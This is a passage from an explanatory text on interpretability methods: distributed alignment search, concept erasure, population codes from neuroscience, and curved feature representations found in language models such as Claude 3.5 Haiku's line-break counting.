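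$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I - K)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + K\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

where $K$ keeps the $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The base run continues from $h'$. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the predicted output. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, but not the model, until the two outputs agree as often as possible. The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which researchers should measure on pairs of inputs that they didn't use to train the rotation.

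Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that computes "$p$ and $q$". The network rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees and outputs yes if the resulting hidden values sum to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94), which sum to 0.60, so the output is no. The input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28), which sum to 1.88, so the output is yes. If the network stores $p$ and $q$ separately, copying $p$ from the second run into the first should change the output to yes. Copying the first neuron's value gives (0.60, 0.94), which sum to 1.54, so the output is still no. But after the rotation is undone, the first coordinate is exactly $p$. Copying that coordinate and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output changes to yes.

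In their first experiment, a network judged whether two pairs of objects were alike in the same way. The right answer is yes for AABB, where both pairs match, and for ABCD, where neither does, but no for ABCC, where only one does. The researchers hypothesized that the network first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. DAS reached an IIA of 100% on its training pairs, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, with chance at 50%. The researchers then searched inside the subspace for "the first pair matches" to see if it just stored the first object. That search reached an IIA of only about 51%, so the subspace apparently encoded the relation itself.

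The same check gave a different result for a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace for whether a word in the first sentence implies its replacement in the second, as "taxi" implies "car", again with an IIA of 100%. A second search inside that subspace found separate parts for the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The model apparently stored both words there, and a later step could work out how they were related. So a perfect IIA for a variable doesn't show that the model has already computed it.

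Another weak point is that researchers have to choose $k$ by trying several values. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by training a mask over the rotated dimensions along with the rotation, so training also determines the size of the subspace.

### Changing one attribute and sparing its neighbours

A subspace can pass this test and still carry much more than the variable it is named for. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark designed to detect this. It covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, continent, language and time zone. To test a proposed subspace for "continent", the researchers copy its values from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" into prompts about Paris. As in the causal editing test for autoencoders, only the target attribute should change, here from Europe to Asia.

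The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes as intended. The Iso score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The final score is the average of the two. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| What the edit swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
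| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| A subspace found with adversarial linear probes | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected coordinates of the residual stream | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| A subspace found with DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A subspace found with multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that does nothing would again score about 50, so only the last two methods clearly beat it on both tests. Autoencoders were at a disadvantage because the researchers passed the imperfect reconstruction back to the model and trained the dictionaries on a small amount of data by current standards. DAS and its variants also had an advantage because they were trained on the kind of swap that the benchmark scores.

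Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Whichever city attribute it targeted, its edits tended to change the continent and time zone too. Huang and colleagues introduced a multi-task version that also penalises changes to other attributes, which removed most of these side effects. Country and language remained hard to separate with all five supervised methods, as did latitude and longitude. That may reflect how the model stores these facts. It is also debatable whether separating such attributes is always right, since if Paris were in Japan, its people might well speak Japanese.

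### Subspaces that work for the wrong reason

DAS looks for any subspace that changes the output as predicted, and it can find one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen. They combine two perpendicular directions:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The first direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but has the same value for both inputs.

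Suppose the output depends only on the second coordinate of an activation, which is dormant, and the first coordinate is disconnected. The source activation is (1, 0) and the base is (−1, 0). Swapping along $v$, which points in the direction (1, 1), adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 1), so the output changes. This change is misleading evidence that $v$ carries the variable, because replacing the whole activation gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. The swap along $v$ uses a difference in the disconnected coordinate to switch on the dormant one.

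This can easily happen in MLP layers, which have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to study how GPT-2 completes "John gave a book to", and found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information elsewhere in the model, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

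Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad because it can also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Even if the definition is too broad, the example above suggests two useful checks. We can compare the swap with a replacement of the whole activation, and we can delete the disconnected part of $v$ and repeat the swap. In the example, the deletion leaves (0, 1), along which the two inputs don't differ, so the effect disappears.

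Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection, arguing that unrestricted nonlinear maps can align almost any algorithm with a network. Geiger and colleagues' definitions also cover nonlinear maps, as long as these are invertible and differentiable, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with a learned invertible function in place of the rotation.

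Consider a network whose two hidden values are simply its inputs $p$ and $q$, and which answers yes if they add up to more than 1.5. One hypothesis is that it stores $p$ and $q$. A rival hypothesis is that it stores $p$ and "$p$ equals $q$", and answers yes if both are true. Both algorithms give the right answer for every input. An unrestricted map can relabel the four hidden states like this:

| Hidden state ($p$, $q$) | Label ($p$, "$p$ equals $q$") | Answer |
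|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | No |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | No |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Yes |

Copying "$p$ equals $q$" from the first state into the third gives the label (1, 1). The map turns this back into the hidden state (1, 1), and the network answers yes, as the rival hypothesis predicts. Every other swap also works, so both hypotheses get an IIA of 100%. The map is effectively a lookup table for the task, so the score shows only that the network keeps the four inputs apart and answers correctly. With a rotation, the same swap cannot raise the sum above 1.21, so the rival hypothesis fails.

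Limiting the search to rotations helps but doesn't completely solve the problem. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks that performed at chance, IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was far wider than the 16-dimensional input. A high IIA is therefore more convincing if the same search fails on a random network of the same size. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also points out that any claim that a network implements an algorithm is relative to a particular alignment between the two.

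### Erasing a concept

Researchers can also remove a variable from a run, rather than copy one in, and see what the model can no longer do. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a removal method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects the activations onto the classifier's nullspace (the directions that don't affect the classifier's output), and trains a new classifier on the result. It repeats this until no linear classifier beats guessing.

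Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy. Later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might be able to use information that survives this kind of erasure.

INLP can also remove too much. In the earlier example with a mean difference of (1, 3), projecting out the best probe left some of the concept readable. A second round would remove the only remaining dimension, erasing the whole activation. Projecting out the mean difference instead removes the concept in one step. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one such projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours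 less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why this works by proving that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant one, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class average. If all classes have the same average, the predictor gives the same output there for every class, so a constant predictor with that output would do at least as well.

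They also found the edit that equalises the averages with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For a concept with two classes, their formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations. The fraction reads the concept with the discriminant, and the edit subtracts that amount along the mean difference. It thus uses the filter for reading and the pattern for removal. With equally large classes in the example above, it changes activations by an average squared distance of 7.5, compared with 10.7 for a perpendicular projection that removes the same direction.

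*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers convex losses, including the usual loss for logistic regression, but not AUROC. Suppose that after erasure a linear score is 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four positive examples and 0 for every negative one. Both classes have an average score of 0, but a positive example outscores a negative one 75% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75.

### Does behaviour change when the information is gone?

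In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the last hidden layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Before any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this test it could see the word it had to predict.

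| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
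| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries easily, but removing them did no harm at this layer. The model may have used them at an earlier layer. Removing parts of speech did far more damage than the random control. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions and removing random dimensions did almost as much damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the size of the effect, but six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

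As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If the damage came only from losing that property, accuracy should recover. It recovered almost completely for fine parts of speech, to 92.7%, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT's individual layers with their more precise method, LEACE. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some part-of-speech information readable. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP. With LEACE, it was mild up to layer 8 and peaked at layer 11, so the earlier peak probably came from INLP's collateral damage.

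They also erased parts of speech from every layer of several language models, fitting each layer's edit after applying the edits to earlier layers. In LLaMA 7B, erasure with LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size had no visible effect. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so how important a concept appears depends heavily on how cleanly the method removes it. In Pythia 12B, LEACE raised the loss to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their frequency alone, so the erasure probably damaged more than the model's knowledge of grammar.

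## Population codes: one quantity carried by many units

Finding a subspace identifies the dimensions that carry a variable, but not how individual units divide up the variable's values. Neuroscientists started with individual units, because for decades they mostly recorded brain cells one at a time. They varied a quantity, such as the direction of a monkey's arm movement, and plotted a cell's average firing rate against it to get the cell's tuning curve. Many tuning curves are so broad that one cell's rate leaves the value very uncertain, but a group of cells can determine it quite precisely. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2000), in *Information Processing with Population Codes*, give the example of place cells in rats. Each cell fires in one small region of a maze, and the regions overlap, so many cells are active wherever the rat is.

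### Recovering the direction of a reach

The best-known demonstration comes from Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*. They trained monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others around it, and recorded 282 cells in the part of the motor cortex that controls the arm. For 224 of these, the firing rate during a movement in direction $s$ roughly followed

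$$f_i(s) = b_i + k_i \cos(s - s_i)$$

where $b_i$ is the cell's baseline, $k_i$ its gain and $s_i$ its preferred direction, and $s - s_i$ is the angle between the two directions. One cell had a baseline of 17.4 spikes per second and a gain of 17.25, so its rate ranged from almost zero to about 35. No cell responded to only one or two neighbouring directions.

To decode the movement, the researchers gave each cell a vector along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its rate from baseline. The sum is the population vector:

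$$P = \sum_i (r_i - b_i)\,c_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the observed rate and $c_i$ is a vector of length one in the preferred direction. A cell that fires below its baseline contributes a vector pointing the opposite way.

Four units in a plane are enough to show how this works. Suppose each has a baseline of 10 and a gain of 8, and the movement is at 30 degrees:

| Preferred direction | Rate | Rate minus baseline | Contribution |
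|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 16.9 | 6.9 | (6.9, 0) |
| 90° | 14.0 | 4.0 | (0, 4.0) |
| 180° | 3.1 | −6.9 | (6.9, 0) |
| 270° | 6.0 | −4.0 | (0, 4.0) |

The 90-degree unit fires at 14 for both 30 and 150 degrees, so its firing rate alone doesn't distinguish them. The four units' contributions add up to (13.9, 8), which points at 30 degrees. Without the 90-degree unit, the sum is (13.9, 4), which points at about 16 degrees. Losing that unit matters less in a larger population. The estimate would be about 23 degrees if the population started with eight evenly spaced units, and 29.5 if it started with 100.

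Subtracting the baseline matters when the preferred directions are unevenly spread. With all four units, raw rates also give 30 degrees because the baselines cancel. Without the 90-degree unit, raw rates give −23 degrees. *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) reports an experiment with 475 cells in which the average error was 34.1 degrees with raw rates and 16.1 degrees after subtracting each cell's average rate.

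In the 1986 experiment, the population vector of all 224 cells missed the true direction by 15.8 degrees on average, compared with about 30 degrees for 12 cells chosen at random. Georgopoulos and colleagues found that the vector's variability fell only slowly beyond about 150 cells. They proved that the method is exact if preferred directions are evenly distributed, each cell's tuning is symmetric around its preferred direction, and baselines and gains are unrelated to preferred direction. Real cells meet these conditions only approximately. Because the researchers recorded the cells separately and combined the recordings afterwards, the experiments could not show how fluctuations in different cells during the same movement affect the estimate.

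### Maximum likelihood and the limits of precision

A cell fires at a slightly different rate each time an animal sees the same thing or makes the same movement. The population vector takes no account of how large these fluctuations are. Maximum-likelihood decoding instead picks the value that makes the observed activity most probable. A common model of neural noise is the Poisson distribution, in which the variance of a spike count equals its mean. If $n_i$ is the number of spikes from cell $i$ in one second, and the cells' noise is independent, the estimate is

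$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \sum_i \big[\,n_i \log f_i(s) - f_i(s)\,\big]$$

In the four-unit example, counts of 17, 14, 3 and 6 are about three times as likely if the direction is 30 degrees as they are if it is 50 degrees. One extra spike from the 180-degree unit would shift an estimate based on these likelihoods more than five times as far as one from the 0-degree unit. The 180-degree unit should fire only about three times, so an extra spike from it is stronger evidence that the direction is different. An extra spike from either unit would move the population vector equally far.

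Crickets have a real code much like this one, in which four cells with preferred directions 90 degrees apart respond to air currents that might come from a predator. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003), in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, calculated that even the population vector could recover the wind direction from these noisy cells to within a few degrees, and that maximum likelihood would do slightly better on average. The advantage of maximum likelihood is usually larger when a population contains many cells with narrower tuning curves. *Simple models for reading neuronal population codes* found that the population vector works best at a particular tuning width, which increases with background activity.

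Fisher information measures how precisely any decoder could estimate the value. For independent noise that follows a normal distribution with roughly constant variance, or a Poisson distribution, it is

$$I(s) = \sum_i \frac{f_i'(s)^2}{\sigma_i^2(s)}$$

where $f_i'$ is the slope of the tuning curve and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the noise. An estimate that is right on average must have a variance of at least $1/I$. In the four-unit example, the slopes at 30 degrees are −4, 6.9, 4 and −6.9 spikes per radian, so $I$ is about 17.6. The standard deviation of the estimate is then at least 0.24 radians, or 14 degrees. The population vector comes fairly close, at about 16 degrees. Having four copies of each unit, with independent noise, would halve both figures.

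The formula depends on slopes, so a unit is least informative about small changes near its peak. The rate of the 90-degree unit drops by only 0.1 when the movement turns from 90 to 100 degrees, but rises by 1.4 when the movement turns from 0 to 10 degrees. Researchers usually describe artificial neurons by the inputs that activate them most. Those inputs show where a tuning curve peaks, but not where the unit best distinguishes neighbouring values.

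### Noise that more units cannot average away

If every cell's noise is independent, adding cells keeps improving the estimate. Real cells share some of their fluctuations, which neuroscientists call noise correlations. Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2016), in *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information*, review a version of Fisher information that includes them:

$$I = f'^\top Q^{-1} f'$$

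Here $f'$ is the vector of slopes and $Q$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The formula closely resembles the one for a linear probe. For two values that differ by a small amount $\delta$, $\delta^2 I$ is the square of the best possible $d'$, and the best weights, $Q^{-1}f'$, are those of the Fisher discriminant.

Correlated noise can lower or raise $I$, depending on the slopes. For two units that each have a noise variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between them, $I$ is 1.33 if both slopes are 1, compared with 2 for independent noise, because a shared upward fluctuation looks like an increase in the value. If one slope is 1 and the other is −1, $I$ rises to 4, because the decoder can subtract one unit from the other and cancel much of the shared noise.

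In a large population, noise that raises all the cells together barely reduces decoding accuracy, because it changes the height of the pattern without moving its peak. *Information-limiting correlations* (2014) identifies the noise that does limit accuracy. Its covariance is proportional to $f_i' f_j'$, so it changes the activity exactly as a small change in the value would, and no decoder can distinguish the two. Kohn and colleagues compare this to judging the angle of a picture that an experimenter rotates slightly on every trial.

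If such noise has strength $\varepsilon$ and the population would otherwise have information $I_0$, the total becomes $1/(1/I_0 + \varepsilon)$. With $I_0 = cN$ for $N$ cells that each contribute $c$ on average, and $I_\infty = 1/\varepsilon$, this gives the formula that Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) used in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*:

$$I_N = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{cN} + \dfrac{1}{I_\infty}}$$

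With $c = 1$ and a limit of 100, a hundred cells carry 50 units of information and 1,900 cells carry 95.

Kafashan and colleagues recorded 273 to 386 cells at once in the visual cortex of mice watching striped patterns drift in eight directions. Information grew more slowly than the number of cells, but it grew in proportion when they removed noise correlations by shuffling the trials separately for each cell. They estimated that tens of thousands of cells, out of the hundreds of thousands in that area, would carry 95% of the information about direction. This extrapolates far beyond the few hundred cells recorded and assumes their formula still holds at that scale. About a third of the cells had no clear tuning, but the researchers kept them because such cells could still help a decoder cancel noise shared with tuned cells, as the second electrode does in the earlier example of filters and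 patterns.

Kohn and colleagues also explain why some limit is unavoidable. The visual cortex has far more cells than the retina has output cells, but it can't contain more information about an image than the retina sends it, so beyond some point more cortical cells can't add information.

### Mixed selectivity and linear readout

Cells in areas such as the prefrontal cortex often respond to combinations of variables, a property called mixed selectivity. This can make individual cells very hard to interpret. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) argues that it also makes the population more useful to the cells that read from it.

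Suppose a monkey must press a button for red under rule A and for green under rule B. One unit, $a$, is 1 for red and 0 for green. Another, $b$, is 1 under rule A and 0 under rule B. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ with a threshold gives the right answer in all four cases. A third unit that fires only for red under rule A has the output $ab$, and now

$$\text{press} = 1 - a - b + 2ab$$

is correct every time. A unit that computed $a + b$ would not help, because a linear readout can already form that sum. The mixing has to be nonlinear. The four cases then span three dimensions instead of two, and a flat boundary can separate four such points under any labelling. The same population could therefore support any other yes-or-no rule about colour and context by changing only the readout weights.

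Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys remembering sequences of objects. They could decode an aspect of the task from the population even after removing individual cells' selectivity for it. The activity had fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This fits the theory but doesn't show that losing dimensions caused the mistakes. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also make decoding more reliable when the decoder isn't linear.

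It is less clear how common nonlinear mixing is. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* says that researchers have found little purely linear mixing. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas it compared.

### The population doctrine and the reply for single neurons

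The population doctrine is the view that populations of neurons, rather than single neurons, are the basic units for explaining what a brain computes. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) review the case for it in *The geometry of cognition*. Neurons in higher brain areas often respond to several things and change their responses during a task, so a single neuron's tuning curve can be misleading. In one experiment, monkeys compared the frequencies of two vibrations separated by a delay. The population carried information about the first frequency throughout the delay, even though the pattern of activity carrying it kept changing.

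Bayones and colleagues still consider single-neuron analysis indispensable. It shows what a cell responds to, how quickly and how reliably, and in many sensory systems tuning curves are still among the most direct descriptions of the code. Population methods often depend on the properties of single cells too. Computing the population vector requires every cell's preferred direction, and the nonlinear mixing that makes a population easy to read happens in individual cells.

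Successful decoding from a population also doesn't show that the brain performs the same decoding. Pouget and colleagues point out that a brain almost never needs to extract a value as a single number, because other populations can compute with the pattern directly. The doctrine is most convincing for circuits whose cells have no stable individual roles, and less convincing where a few tuning curves already explain the behaviour. Researchers would have to establish which case applies to a given circuit, as they must for neurons in a language model.

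### Population codes, superposition, subspaces and directions

In a population code, many units carry one variable, and adding units with independent noise makes the code more precise. Superposition represents more variables than there are dimensions by having them share the same units, and each reading becomes less precise as more variables are active. A polysemantic neuron could belong to either arrangement, or to both.

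Similar interference can occur in a population code when two values of its variable are present at once, as Pouget and colleagues mention for overlapping motions. Suppose two sets of dots move through each other at 30 and 150 degrees, and the four units' responses above baseline add. Their sum is exactly the pattern for a single movement at 90 degrees, though nothing is moving in that direction. Units with narrower tuning could show two separate peaks.

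A subspace is the span of the activity, while a population code also specifies how the units' tuning curves cover the values. The four rates above are

$$10 + 8\,(\cos s,\ \sin s,\ -\cos s,\ -\sin s)$$

which trace a circle in a plane, like the weekdays in the previous section. Two hundred units of this kind would still occupy only a plane. Seven units that each fire on a different day of the week span six dimensions around their average, even though they carry one variable. The size of a subspace therefore doesn't determine how many units or variables are involved. Rotating the activation space would also leave the plane intact while changing every unit's tuning curve.

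A dense direction, which has weight on many units, can also carry a single quantity. The quantity is then a position along a straight line in activation space, so each unit's response changes linearly with it and only the size of the pattern changes. In a population code with peaked tuning curves, the quantity is a position along a curve in that space, and different units become active as it changes.

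In a simple example, three units respond to temperature, with peak responses of 1 at 10, 20 and 30 degrees. Each unit's response falls linearly to zero over ten degrees on either side of its peak. At 23 degrees, their activity is (0, 0.7, 0.3). A linear probe with weights (10, 20, 30) decodes this as exactly 23, and it is correct for every temperature from 10 to 30. The probe's success does not show that the network stores temperature along one direction.

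Suppose we take the activity at 20 degrees, (0, 1, 0), and add half of the pattern for 30 degrees minus the pattern for 10. The probe reads the result, (−0.5, 1, 0.5), as 30 degrees, but the real pattern for 30 degrees is (0, 0, 1). To check whether temperature is represented as an amount along a line, we can average the patterns for 10 and 30 degrees. If it were, the average would be the pattern for 20, but here it is (0.5, 0, 0.5).

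### What changes without spiking noise

An artificial network normally computes the same activation every time it processes the same input. The noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ is then zero, so Fisher information is infinite wherever a tuning curve has any slope. Averaging out random spikes therefore can't explain why an artificial network spreads a quantity over many units.

Interference between concepts creates a similar problem. Two texts about a temperature of 20 degrees produce different activations because they differ in topic, tone and much else. If $Q$ is the covariance of activations among texts that share the same temperature, $f'^\top Q^{-1} f'$ measures how well a linear probe can distinguish neighbouring temperatures. Spreading a quantity over more dimensions can still help, since random directions overlap less in a wider space. The input determines this variation, so running the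 model again won't average it out as it would spiking noise. A decoder that also reads the other concepts can subtract their effects.

Some interference remains no matter how many units there are. If texts about hotter weather tend to mention summer, and "summer" changes the activations exactly as a higher temperature does, no decoder can separate the two from those activations. Expanding the representation doesn't add information either. An MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, but the neurons' outputs contain no information about the text that wasn't already in the MLP's input.

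The extra neurons can make information easier to read when they have nonlinear mixed selectivity, like the "Michael Jordan" neuron described earlier. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found that about 21.6% of units in a recurrent network trained to choose between colour and motion responded to both the task rule and the stimulus. This count doesn't show how many units combined the two nonlinearly.

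Tuning curves also require a choice of units. Brain cells and MLP neurons are natural choices, but the coordinates of the residual stream are not, because a rotation that leaves the network's output unchanged would change all their tuning curves. Researchers therefore need other units for the residual stream, such as sparse autoencoder features.

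## Curved structures in language models, and the features that tile them

Many emails, scanned books and source files break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is a list of tokens with no visible layout. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count as a position along a curve, and that sparse features cover the curve much as place cells cover a maze.

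One of their prompts has lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line. In a matching prompt about tin, adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to only 46 characters, so the model writes the word on the same line.

### Counting characters along a curve

The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on an early layer predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. As with the temperature example in the previous section, this accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. They therefore averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve in that six-dimensional subspace.

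The sparse features came from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million features responded smoothly to the character count. For example, one fired between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so both were active at 50. The ranges were wider at higher counts. Reconstructing the activations from these ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' decoder vectors.

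A curve is a compromise between two simpler arrangements. If the counts lay along a straight line, the model would need either very long vectors for high counts or very small steps between neighbouring ones. If each count had its own dimension, the model would need 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length, but certain distant counts end up with slightly similar vectors, which causes some interference.

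Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. Deleting the curve's subspace from an early layer made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. In the aluminum prompt, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, only within the six dimensions. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

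### Comparing the count with the line width

The model also needs the line width. The activation at each line-break token represents the length of the line that just ended as a position on a similar curve. Attention heads compare positions on the two curves. A head turns the current token's activation into a query vector and the activations of earlier tokens into key vectors. It takes information mainly from tokens whose keys have a large dot product with the query.

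In the residual stream, the probe vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine is only about 0.25. Heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads transform the vectors so that the cosine rises to almost 1. After this transformation, the best match for a width is a count slightly below it, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break near the end of the line.

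In a simplified version, a count $i$ lies at an angle of $2i$ degrees on a circle, a width $k$ lies at $2k$ degrees, and the head rotates the counts by 10 degrees. The dot product is then

$$\cos(2k - 2i - 10^\circ)$$

which is largest when five characters remain. This works equally well for 45 characters in a line of 50 and for 95 in a line of 100. If counts and widths lay on straight lines through the origin, the dot product would be proportional to $ik$ and would simply keep growing as the line got longer.

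The head in this example gives the same result for 3 remaining characters as for 7. Similarly, one of Claude's boundary heads can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Claude has several such heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates the values that a single head confuses.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary calculated from average activations predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors occurred because the model had predicted a different next word.

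Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers disrupt it. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without making the line longer, diverted these heads and disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and many also diverted the heads.

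Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Describing it with features breaks a simple rotation into many separate interactions, a needless complication they call a "complexity tax". Describing the curve is simpler, but requires knowing which variable to plot. Their first attempt, using probes and interventions without features, made little progress because they had trained probes for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position and line width. They learned from the features which quantities to study.

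### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues asked how well sparse autoencoders represent curved structures in general. They model an activation as

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

where $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold for concept $i$ and $S$ is the small set of concepts present. The activation for "a hot Thursday" would be the sum of a point on a temperature curve and a point on the weekday circle. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this "additive mixture of manifolds" reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

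A dictionary can represent a manifold in three ways. In compact capture, a small group of features spans the manifold's subspace. All of them fire at every point, and their strengths determine the position. In shattering, each feature fires in one small region, such as a single weekday, and the regions barely overlap. In dilution, several overlapping features fire at each point and the active group changes gradually along the manifold, so no small group can reconstruct all of it. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

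Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* illustrates tiling with temperature. A feature labelled cold weather fires at one end of the manifold, and a feature labelled extreme heat fires at the other. On its own, this is weak evidence of a curve. Feature activations can't be negative, so even if temperature lay along a straight line through the middle of the data, a dictionary would need one feature for each end.

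Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture occurs under four conditions. The manifold must lie in a flat space of $k$ dimensions, and the dictionary must contain $k$ features whose decoder vectors span exactly that space. The cosine between any two decoder vectors in the dictionary must be below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value, which is 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for a curve that spans six dimensions, like the one for character counts. The reconstruction error must be small. An idealised encoder will then represent the manifold with those $k$ features, up to an error proportional to the reconstruction error.

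The theorem assumes that training has found the right $k$ features. Real dictionaries often violate the condition on cosines, because split features, such as the three for base64 text, can have decoder vectors close together. The idealised encoder can also give features negative strengths. If strengths must be positive, two features can reach only the wedge between their vectors, so covering a circle around the origin takes at least three.

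To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built data from eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed the resulting 48 manifolds at random angles in 128 dimensions. Each test input was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features, 3 to 25 of them active at a time. For each manifold, they selected about as many features as its subspace has dimensions and measured how well these alone reconstructed its contribution to the input.

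Capture was best with about four active features. Unrelated manifolds shared features when fewer were active, and redundant features fired at each point when many more were. Even the best capture must have been incomplete, because the manifolds need 2.6 dimensions on average, so spanning four of them at once takes about ten active features.

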